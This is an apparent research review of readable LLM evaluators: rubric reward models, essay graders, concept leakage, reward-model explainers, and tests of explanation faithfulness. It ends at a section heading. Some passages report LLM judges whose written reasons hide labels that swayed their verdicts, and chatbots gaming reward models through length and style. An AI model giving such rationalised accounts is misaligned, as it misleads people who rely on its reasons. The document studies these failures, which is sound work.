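In the simplest design, an expert writes a weighted rubric, an LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and a program adds up the points. Suppose an answer to a medical question earns 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for advice to see a doctor and 2 for a warning about side effects. An answer with only the right diagnosis gets 5, but so does one that gets the diagnosis wrong and includes both the advice and the warning. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) criticises simple sums for this reason. A person who sees the result for each criterion can still tell the two answers apart. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, counts this detail as an advantage over reward models that output a single number.

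Experts take a long time to write rubrics, so several groups derive them from preference data instead. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Auto-Rubric. A language model reads a prompt, two responses and which one annotators preferred, then writes criteria that would explain the choice. An LLM judge applies the criteria to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong response, the first model revises the criteria, up to ten times.

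The resulting pile of criteria is repetitive. To thin it out, a program turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and keeps the set R with the highest coding rate:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|} E^\top E\right)$$

E holds the vectors, |R| is the number of criteria, and Xie and colleagues set ε to 0.5. With vectors of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. An exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. New pairs soon stopped adding anything, and the process ended after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria. The model then grouped these under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context.

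Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, keep a much larger bank of criteria and learn a weight for each. They argue that criteria such as clarity describe good answers in general but rarely separate two close ones. Their method, SVR, therefore has a language model propose criteria that the preferred response in a pair meets better than the other. To compare responses a and b to a prompt x, a judge marks both on each criterion i. The result zᵢ is 1 if only a passes, −1 if only b passes and 0 otherwise, with 0.25 added or subtracted according to which one the judge thinks is better on that criterion. A weighted sum gives the verdict:

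$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

Here wᵢ is the criterion's general weight and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the prompt, which a small neural network estimates from the prompt's words. Response a wins if F is positive. Suppose two criteria are relevant, with α × w equal to 0.6 and 0.3. If only a passes the first and only b passes the second, F = 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375, so a wins.

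The main training loss is the same as for ordinary reward models, except that F replaces the gap between two scores. The name refers to support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the cases nearest to it. After each round of training, a program selects the pairs that the evaluator gets wrong or barely gets right. A language model writes plausible but inferior responses to the same prompts, then adds criteria that would show that these are inferior. Criteria that carry little weight and rarely apply are removed.

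*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a new rubric for every pair of responses. A large language model creates the training examples by assessing each response separately, supporting its findings with quotations, and then writing a short rubric that explains the difference. The researchers keep a rubric only if a judge applying it picks the preferred response. They use 3,000 examples to train the rubric writer and another 3,000 to train the judge.

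### Building a readable grader

Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, built AnalyticScore to mark short answers in school tests. One question asks how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. A language model reads students' answers and extracts up to 15 statements that occur in them, such as that pandas and koalas both eat mainly one plant. For each new answer r, a model gives every statement cᵢ a label f(r, cᵢ): 2 for a direct paraphrase, 1 for a partial one and 0 for none. A regression fitted to human scores supplies a weight for each label of each statement, and the grader adds them up:

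$$\eta = \sum_i w_{i,\,f(r,c_i)}$$

The score depends on which thresholds η passes. Suppose an answer earns 1.4 for one statement and 0.3 for a partial paraphrase of another, and the thresholds for one, two and three points are 0, 1.5 and 2.5. The total is 1.7, so the answer gets two points. A teacher who thinks the partial paraphrase is a full one, worth 1.2, can change the label and redo the sum. The total is then 2.6, and the answer gets three points.

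*EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) grades essays using a concept bottleneck with eight concepts: thesis clarity, use of evidence, organisation, grammar, vocabulary, sentence variety, critical thinking and fluency. A teacher can correct a concept score and get a new grade at once. The concept scorer and the grading function are trained together on a loss that adds the grade error to a multiple of the concept error. The concept labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

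### Results against opaque baselines

| Readable evaluator | Benchmark | Readable | Opaque | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric, 8B judge | Average of four general benchmarks | 84.6% | 82.0% (same base model) | Won |
| Auto-Rubric, 8B judge | Average of four general benchmarks | 84.6% | 90.9% (best model) | Lost |
| SVR | RubricBench, a set of hard pairs | 82.8% | 61.0% | Won |
| SVR | Average over three general benchmarks | 87.2% | 90.3% | Lost |
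| CDRRM, 14B | Average of three general benchmarks | 88.3% | 81.4% | Won |
| CDRRM, 14B | RewardBench alone | 92.8% | 95.1% | Lost |
| AnalyticScore | ASAP-SAS, ten school test questions | 0.72 | 0.78 | Lost |
| EssayCBM | Automated Essay Scoring, average of four versions | 79.9% | 79.7% | Matched |

Whether Auto-Rubric beats a trained reward model depends on which model it is compared with. Using a rubric derived from only 70 pairs, it beat a reward model that started from the same language model, Qwen3-8B, and trained on 26 million pairs. But it lost by 6 points to another 8-billion-parameter model in the same series. Using a judge with 235 billion parameters narrowed the gap to 1.6 points.

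Most of the accuracy also comes from the judge. Qwen3-8B averaged 81.8% with no rubric, so Auto-Rubric added less than 3 points. SVR added only 0.2 points on the general benchmarks, where its judge scored 87.0% on its own. SVR did much better than the opaque baseline at checking precise instructions (81.9% against 64.1%) but much worse on safety in RewardBench 2 (72.4% against 96.7%). Only 33 of SVR's 1,024 criteria concern safety, because the training data contained few safety cases.

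CDRRM beats older opaque models by a wide margin but trails the best one in Xie and colleagues' comparison. That model scored 97.8% on RewardBench and 96.0% on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to length and style, while CDRRM scored 92.8% and 87.6%. Liu and colleagues report that rubrics raised an untuned 8B judge's average from 76.4% to 85.8%. However, their judge scored 79.7% on RewardBench without a rubric, while the same language model scored 92.9% for Xie and colleagues, who let it reason first and took the majority of five verdicts. More reasoning may therefore provide some of the gain that comes from a rubric.

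The AnalyticScore figures are quadratic weighted kappas, which measure agreement with human scores and count large errors more than small ones. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. Two human scorers reached 0.88 with each other. On science questions, AnalyticScore came within 0.04 of the best opaque model, but it fell 0.09 short on literature questions, where good answers take more varied forms. It beat GPT-4.1, which reached 0.63 when given a scoring guide and sample answers. EssayCBM was slightly more accurate than its baseline in three of four versions, but it was behind in three of four on macro-F1, which gives rare grades as much weight as common ones. These differences are too small and mixed to show that EssayCBM's readable design helps or hurts its performance.

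Readable criteria may have advantages that accuracy on pairs doesn't measure. *AMARIS* (2026) compared chatbots trained with a rubric to chatbots trained with a single overall score from the same scoring model. Removing the rubric lowered results on seven benchmarks by 1.2 to 3.9 points, even when the scoring model had reference answers. Xie and colleagues found less gaming through length and formatting with Auto-Rubric than with the opaque reward model. A chatbot trained with the opaque model won 55.1% of comparisons, but 50.3% after an adjustment for style. The same adjustment raised the win rate of a chatbot trained with Auto-Rubric from 54.2% to 57.0%.

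### Rubrics written by models and by people

A rubric can be readable and still contain the wrong criteria. To find out how often this happens, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,147 pairs of responses for *RubricBench*. They chose pairs with complex instructions, with hidden reasoning errors, or in which the worse response looked better because it was longer, tidier or more confident. Experts wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Seven language models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the experts' rubric.

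| Rubric | Accuracy of the seven judges |
|---|---|
| None | 39–57% |
| Written by the judge | 47–60% |
| Written by experts | 73–85% |

Every model scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the experts' rubric than with its own. Some scored below 50% without a rubric because the pairs were chosen to mislead. Generating more rubrics didn't help, and GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Adding more human criteria did help, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight.

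The models mostly wrote criteria the experts considered irrelevant or missed what they considered essential. Across five methods of generating rubrics, 54% to 76% of the criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, and the methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Auto-Rubric recovered 40% and scored 56.8%. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge rejected the response that asked and accepted one that assumed 3%.

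Bad rubrics can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *C2* (2026), rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly raised one judge's accuracy from 61.0% to 74.7%, while rubrics it rated poorly lowered it to 49.3%. Part of this difference comes from the rating method, since GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on whether they separated the preferred response from the other. But *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it followed its own rubrics.

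SVR nearly closed the gap without human rubrics, scoring 82.8% on RubricBench against 83.1% for the experts' rubrics with the same judge. So language models can write effective criteria if preference data are used to select and weight them. Accuracy dropped to 64.3% when Sun and colleagues gave the selected criteria equal weight, so the weights are essential. SVR and the experts' rubrics still differed on 27% of the pairs, with one leading to the right verdict and the other to the wrong one. For example, when a user asked for a self-introduction to be polished, SVR rated a neat list of suggestions above a revised text, because it had no criterion for whether the response had done the task.

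### What a reader still cannot see

Even a good rubric leaves much of the decision to the judge. Auto-Rubric has no weights or formula, so the judge simply receives the rubric in its instructions and returns a choice. Xie and colleagues tested each of the five headings alone and found that, when the judge chose a response, it chose the preferred one only 59% to 68% of the time, depending on the heading. Removing any one heading lowered accuracy by about 4 to 7 points, so all five matter, but the rubric doesn't specify what the judge should do when they conflict.

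Judges also override unambiguous criteria. One of the human rubrics in RubricBench required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that response B failed this requirement but still chose B for its better explanation. Zhang and colleagues found several such cases, in which a person who applied the rubric correctly would have predicted the wrong verdict.

AnalyticScore has an explicit formula, so the only uncertainty is in the labels. Kim and colleagues had seven people with teaching experience label 150 answer-statement pairs. The cheapest labelling model agreed well with the majority of them, with kappas of 0.90 in science, 0.72 for informational texts and about 0.81 for literature. But it did poorly on partial paraphrases, so a student who half-states an idea can't be confident of how the grader will label it. People didn't fully agree on the labels either.

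SVR's length is a problem. Its 1,024 criteria average 15 words each, or about 15,000 words in total. Only six criteria apply to any one prompt, and the choice depends only on the prompt, so an operator could announce them before anyone writes a response. But an opaque neural network chooses them, and often only a few of the six have learned weights. The rest are fillers that a program picks for variety and gives a weight of 1.

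CDRRM's rubrics are short, but they are generated only after both responses have been written. In one example, one of the two responses stopped mid-sentence, and the rubric's first rule was that the answer must not do so. Such a rule may explain the verdict well, but nobody could have read it beforehand, so for the person submitting work it is closer to a generated explanation than to a published standard.

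Concept bottlenecks can hide information inside the concept scores, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people in photographs as male and stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". An essay scorer could likewise raise its score for evidence from 0.62 to 0.64 whenever an essay is long. The grade would then depend on length, although no concept mentions it, and a teacher would see nothing odd. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage by the condition

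$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where I is mutual information, Y the final label, Cᵢ the true value of the concept and Ĉᵢ the model's score for it. The model's score then carries more information about the label than the concept itself does. If the list of concepts omits something that matters, leakage lets the model use it anyway, which can help accuracy but misleads anyone who takes the scores at face value.

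Accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that models with similar accuracy can leak different amounts and respond differently when people correct their concept scores. A model can also have a low leakage score without being transparent. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with almost no leakage predicted the label from the image and bypassed its concepts altogether. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues developed a leakage measure that also behaved as expected in preliminary tests on models whose two parts learn together from continuous concept scores. EssayCBM's two parts also learn together, but Chaudhary and colleagues report no test for leakage, so the grade may depend on more than its eight scores.

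### Whether readability has to cost accuracy

The conventional view is that making an evaluator readable reduces its accuracy. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes rule sets, decision trees and linear models as readable but often less accurate on complex tasks, and deep neural networks as often more accurate but hard to read. The statistician Leo Breiman gave this view its best-known form in 2001, when he argued that the most accurate models are generally not the simple ones. He called this the Occam dilemma.

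The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects this dilemma. In a 2019 article, Rudin urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones, because an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin uses another of Breiman's ideas to argue against the dilemma. Breiman had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

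Early evidence came from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman's article that making models more complex had brought no gain. Models with 27 to 36 applicant characteristics did equally well on new cases. Readable models that add up a separate curve for each characteristic did slightly better than opaque ones, perhaps because they were easier to debug. Later experiments with newer credit data also found no trade-off between readability and accuracy. But a sum of 27 curves is readable mainly to an analyst who can inspect it, and few applicants could work it out by hand.

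Other studies find that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate. It also describes a study of public policy settings that found no direct trade-off, but the supposedly interpretable models in that study were not inherently easier to explain. That result supports the claim in *Improving Explanations* (2026) that the dispute persists partly because researchers have no objective measure of interpretability.

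The loss from using readable rules can also be concentrated in a small group of cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested readable rules for allocating donated kidneys. The rules settled 93.5% of cases, and the average cost of decisions was 9.1% higher than with an opaque model. About two-thirds of the increase came from a difficult 14.2% of kidneys. An operator could use readable rules for the rest with little loss, but the people in the difficult cases may most need an explanation.

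*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found a trade-off between accuracy and readability even among readable models. Linear models became more accurate when developers added many more terms, but the extra terms made them harder to read. Very small decision trees took up to a hundred times as much computing time to find as ordinary ones, so developers can sometimes get a simpler model by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy.

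Rudin's case is strongest when the inputs already mean something to people, as a borrower's income and payment history do. Essays and chatbot answers first have to be turned into such features, which can lose information. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* also cites a proof that any finite, fixed list of criteria completely misses some possible set of preferences. People's actual preferences may not be among those missed, and Auto-Rubric's quick saturation suggests that a short list covers much of what annotators want. Still, the best opaque reward models score several points higher on general benchmarks, so the evidence currently suggests that readable evaluators of text are modestly less accurate.

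### Accuracy is not predictability

These benchmarks measure how often an evaluator agrees with people, but understanding an evaluator means being able to predict its verdicts. If an opaque model agrees with people on 90% of pairs, someone who shares their preferences can predict 90% of its verdicts without knowing how it works. A readable rule would be most useful for the other 10%, where the evaluator departs from what people want. None of these tests gave people the rule and asked them to predict those verdicts. Kim and colleagues' annotators came closest, but they labelled statements rather than predicting scores.

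Sun and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how well a sensible but uninformed reader might predict SVR's verdicts. The experts' rubrics and SVR were each right on about 83% of the 1,147 pairs in RubricBench, but they agreed on 840. Someone who judged every pair as the experts' rubrics did would have predicted SVR's verdict 73% of the time. But an LLM judge applied both sets of criteria, so this figure doesn't show how well people would do, or whether reading SVR's own criteria would help them.

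## Model-only tests: training explanations and checking them against the evaluator

An operator that keeps an opaque evaluator for its accuracy can have a language model explain the verdicts. Testing those explanations on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often test them with models alone. Some test whether an explanation is faithful by editing a submission in the way it implies and checking whether the evaluator's score changes. Others give the explanation to another language model in place of a human reader and measure how well that model predicts the explained model's output.

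### Training an explainer on the evaluator's scores

RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, explains why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation describes a single behaviour, such as solving a problem step by step. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored response should lower its score. Researchers can test both predictions by scoring the edited responses with the reward model, without needing to know in advance what the model has learned.

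In the first stage of training, a smaller model learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o writes for 4,825 pairs of responses. GPT-4o is told which response scored higher but has no other information about the reward model, so its explanations are educated guesses.

The smaller model then learns which guesses hold up. It produces four batches of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and a program removes repeats. For each remaining explanation, a language model looks for the behaviour in both responses and quotes the phrases that show it. The system drops the explanation unless the behaviour is clearly stronger in the higher-scored response. GPT-5.4-mini then edits both responses around those phrases, with instructions to leave everything else alone, including mistakes. An explanation m passes both checks if

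$$r(x, y^L_{+m}) - r(x, y^L) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad r(x, y^H_{-m}) - r(x, y^H) < 0$$

Here r is the reward model's score, x the prompt, yᴸ the lower-scored response and yᴴ the higher-scored one. The subscripts +m and −m mark the versions with the behaviour added and removed, respectively.

For each pair, the explanations that pass both checks form a set M⁺, and an equal number that don't form a set M⁻. A method called direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer to favour the first set by minimising

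$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(M^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(M^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M^-)}\right]\right)$$

π is the probability that the explainer gives to a set of explanations, π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is 0.1. At the start both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of M⁺ and halves that of M⁻, the loss falls to 0.63. The formula has the same form as the loss for reward models, except that the reward model now takes the annotators' place and supplies the preferences.

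### About half the explanations still fail

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three public reward models, with three explanations per pair. The table gives the share of explanations that passed both checks, followed by what they call preference prediction accuracy.

| Explainer | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% / 74.6% | 35.0% / 79.2% | 38.1% / 76.9% |
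| Qwen3-4B, imitation only | 32.3% / 73.6% | 27.1% / 60.8% | 38.0% / 78.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, after feedback from the reward model | 48.4% / 91.6% | 41.4% / 86.2% | 42.9% / 86.8% |

Feedback from the reward model helped every time, including with two larger explainers, and it enabled a model with 4 billion parameters to outperform its teacher, GPT-4o. The gain was also similar across three training runs with different random seeds on RM-Mistral, which gave pass rates between 42.9% and 44.5%.

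Even so, most explanations failed at least one check. In the best case, FsfairX with Qwen3-4B, 48% passed both checks, 27% passed one and 25% passed neither. At that rate, someone given three explanations of a verdict should expect one or two to fail a check. Some failures may come from bad edits, or from behaviours that help one response but not the other. Bad edits are probably a minor cause, because two LLM judges rated a sample of the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for making the intended change and little else.

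The checks are also lenient, because any movement in the right direction counts. An edit that moved scores at random would pass each check half the time and both a quarter of the time. An edit can change more than the behaviour it targets. For a prompt asking why cattle can fly, the explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But the original response contradicted itself about whether cattle have wings, so the gain may come from stating the right answer clearly rather than stating it first.

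Passing also doesn't mean that the advice is enough to win. The better response about cattle scored 7.06, so the improved one would still have lost. All 15 successful additions that He and colleagues print likewise raised the score by too little to change the verdict.

To measure preference prediction accuracy, a judge model reads an explanation and the same two responses it was written about, then picks the response that fits the explanation better. Unlike forward simulation, this doesn't involve a new case. The explainer already had access to the result, so it only had to describe something that the winner has and the loser lacks. If only the winner mentioned Paris, "mentions Paris" would score perfectly even if the mention had no effect on the reward model's choice. For FsfairX, at least 43% of the explanations pointed to the right response but failed one of the checks.

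Some of the successful explanations are informative because the reward model was wrong. One prompt asked for v in the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where the answer is −1. The reward model gave 4.8 to a response that worked through several steps to reach 24, and 2.4 to one that just said 4. A person who knew only mathematics would have had no basis for predicting which response would score higher. According to the explanation, the model favoured the steps. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

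A reader might get more from general patterns than from explanations of single pairs. In a study by He and colleagues, language models condensed the explanations for 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral into 15 preferences, including direct answers, ordered steps, a friendly tone and, sometimes, an explicit statement of confidence. A person could learn that list in a few minutes, but nobody tested whether it predicts new scores.

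The explainer's developers also used it to improve the reward model. They took explanations that had passed both checks, from cases where the reward model disagreed with people, and used them to write responses that were superficially attractive but worse. Retraining RM-Mistral on a mixture of these and ordinary examples raised its accuracy on a test of resistance to gaming from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2%. So explanations can help developers repair an evaluator even before anyone has shown that they help people predict it.

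### Explanations from a preset list

An earlier method, from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), also edits responses but doesn't train an explainer. It starts from a list of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrites the winning response to make it worse and the losing response to make it better. The reward model then compares each edited response with the unedited version of the other response.

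If the preference flips, the edit is a counterfactual, which suggests that the attribute mattered. If it doesn't flip, the edit is a semifactual, which shows that this change alone wasn't enough. In one example, a student asks for advice about exams. Making the better answer vaguer lowered its score, but it still won, whereas making it encourage cheating made it lose.

This test is more demanding than RewardExplainer's because the verdict has to change, not just the score. Jiang and colleagues found at least one edit that flipped the verdict for each of the two responses in 80% of comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness and 69% from one about harmlessness. The figure was only 33% for a third dataset, whose responses were about 800 words long, so the method often can't identify what would have changed the result for long submissions.

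The method can show that two evaluators reach the same verdict for different reasons. Two reward models both preferred a response that declined to reveal private information about a phone number. One switched its preference when the response was edited to be less relevant or less assertive, among other changes. The other switched only when an edit made the response less sensitive or less informative. Their verdicts on the original pair did not reveal this difference, which matters to anyone trying to predict their next verdict. The method also exposed odd preferences. One model gave a higher score to a refusal to help with betting on dog fights after an edit made the refusal disrespectful to the user.

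He and colleagues report that explanations based on the 15 attributes passed both checks only 21.1% of the time for FsfairX and had a preference prediction accuracy of 74.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair and choose three attributes, whereas Jiang and colleagues edit the responses along all 15 and report what the reward model did. Jiang and colleagues' reports are accurate for the edits tested, even if they don't generalise.

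The preset list also misses any preference that isn't on it, and a word like "clarity" gives a writer little idea of what to change. Explaining each new verdict with the list takes 30 edits, while RewardExplainer needs edits only during training and can then explain a new pair in one pass. But an operator that skips the edits sends out unchecked explanations. It could instead check each one and withhold those that fail. If failures were independent, the best version of RewardExplainer would still have at least one explanation left for 86% of verdicts.

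### When a judge explains its own verdict

An LLM judge can write reasons for its own verdicts, but these are not necessarily more reliable than another model's guesses. Developers often ask a judge for the verdict first and the reason second. A language model produces text in order, so a reason that follows the verdict can't have influenced it. The judge has been trained to write text that fits what came before, and a plausible defence of the verdict can fit without mentioning what caused the verdict. Justifying a decision with reasons other than the ones that produced it is called rationalisation.

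Researchers test for this by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the verdict changes and whether the written reason mentions the alteration. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of factual answers and pairs of stories with invented labels, such as a note that one was written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. If a judge picks the first response in 80% of pairs when that response is labeled "new" and in 50% when it is labeled "old", the shift is 30 percentage points.

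| Judge and material | Labels | Shift in verdicts (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | New or old | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | New or old | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | New or old | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

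Changing the date often changes Claude 3 Haiku's verdict, but someone who studied its reasons would never learn that dates matter. The last row shows the opposite error: the author's ethnicity often appeared in Qwen3-235B's reasons but barely affected its verdicts, so a reader would expect a bias that hardly exists. Averaged over all labels and judges, verdicts shifted by 18 points for factual answers, where the labels appeared in 10% of the reasons, and by 23 points for stories, where they appeared in 2%. Labels for the author's gender had little effect and never appeared in the reasons. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that reasons from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often left out labels that affected their verdicts.

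A judge model's explanation can change even when its verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models judge two paraphrases of the same summary, each with a false label saying what kind of system wrote it. When a judge gave the same verdict with and without the labels, Mistral-7B's explanations echoed the false labels about 43% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B's 25% to 35%, while the other three judges' did so at most 10% of the time. Overall, the wording of the explanations also changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is hard to interpret because 0.5 already means that two texts are unrelated, and these texts defended the same choice.

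Changing the order of work reduces the problem. In a procedure that Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It must then score from those notes alone, without editing them. When the researchers showed the judges false labels and then the true ones, judges working in the usual way changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges with locked notes.

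Listing criteria without locking the notes didn't have this effect. Judges that only had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency still changed their verdicts 76% to 82% of the time, and padding swayed them more than it swayed judges with no criteria. A written rubric can therefore give a judge more ways to rationalise a verdict.

This evidence comes from models that are old or small by late 2026 standards, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The reasons newer judges give may more accurately reflect how they decide, but those reasons would need the same test before a reader could rely on them.

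### True reasons that don't change the outcome

An explanation can also be true and still lead an applicant to the wrong prediction. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied systems with written rules, where a program can work out exactly which changes would reverse a refusal. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and a home suitable to live in, either of which rules out admission. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high. But if the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would have refused it again because of the home.

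If several independent reasons each justify a refusal, the applicant must address all of them. An explanation therefore works only if it cites something from every reason, or a fact they all share. In six of the seven rule systems, when a refusal had two or more reasons, citing only one was not enough at least 95% of the time.

Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. For refusals with several reasons, checking whether an explanation cited a true reason was no better than chance at identifying which explanations would help the applicant. Of 17,859 explanations with full marks on one measure of correctness, 37% would have left the applicant refused. The strongest models gave enough information in 92% to 99% of these cases. Asking for every applicable rule also helped every open model that had room to improve.

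No program can list all the reasons for a learned evaluator's refusal. The edits that Jiang and colleagues use come closest, because they test whether the verdict changes. An edit could in principle combine several changes, but the number of combinations grows quickly, with 105 pairs and 455 triples for 15 attributes.

### Models as substitute readers

None of these checks involves a reader. Simulatability scores are supposed to add one by having a second model, called the simulator, read the explanation and try to predict what the explained model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used this test to compare two sources of explanations. The explained models answered questions about a passage, but the same comparison also applies to evaluators.

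One source of explanations was feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input affected the output by altering the parts and measuring the change. This produces a ranking of words or sentences, which a fixed template turned into text, for instance by quoting a sentence and stating that the model relied mainly on it. The other source was the model's own account, written either after its answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it.

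The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same passage. It predicted the model's answer to the second question, first without the explanation of the earlier answer and then with it. The score is the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation.

| Explanation | Gain across three models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
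| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's own reason, written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Fluent wording didn't help, and the stiff template with a full sentence did several times better than GPT-4o-mini's smoother version. Reasons written after the answer did much worse than reasoning written before it, as one would expect if many of the later reasons were rationalisations.

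But only part of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning comes from knowing the model better. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from information that would help predict any model that had read the passage. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Llama's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the simulator correctly switched its prediction from a date to "no answer". The simulator could have found that fact by reading the passage more carefully.

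Another automated test gave a different ranking. It trained a small model on the explained model's answers, with or without the explanations, and then measured how well the small model imitated the explained model on new questions. Step-by-step reasoning helped again, but the explanations that quoted influential sentences no longer had a consistent advantage. So even in tests without people, an explanation's usefulness depends on its intended user and how it is used.

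### Simulators that bypass the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) found a more basic problem, which is that simulators can often predict a model's output by doing the model's task themselves. The models being explained were text classifiers, with tasks such as inferring a person's occupation from a biography or deciding whether a film review was positive. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would match the classifier 50% of the time.

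On several datasets, simulators given only a task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, matched the classifier more than 70% of the time. Even a simulator that matched every correct answer would have to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 70%, so the simulators apparently had difficulty with the same cases as the classifier.

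Adding explanations changed few predictions. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both led to the same score of 0.712. Telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, because the simulator couldn't rely as much on its own answer. Poché and colleagues say this shows that simulators' existing knowledge of the task usually outweighs the explanations, but doesn't prove that simulators ignore them.

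Hiding the class names, so that the simulator has to predict "Class 0" instead of "surgeon", is the obvious remedy, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only named the class, and it beat every real method even though it contained no information about how the classifier decides.

A related test has a similar flaw. Researchers use models to score explanations of features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model. The scorer is given an explanation and a snippet of text with some words marked, and must decide whether the explanation describes the marked words. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that one widely used collection nearly always places the word that activates the feature in the middle of the snippet. Simply answering "yes" whenever the middle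 word is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over true and false examples, while language models that were given the explanations were right 83.8% of the time. Chen had to reconstruct some of the marks from the software, but a rule that only counted the marks, which relied less on the reconstruction, was still right 96.9% of the time.

Chen also shows how to detect the problem by giving the scorer explanations that belong to other features. On snippets without the positional clue, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 when it had the right explanations and at 0.013 when they were shuffled. So models can use an explanation when the test leaves them no easier way to answer.

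### What model readers imply about human ones

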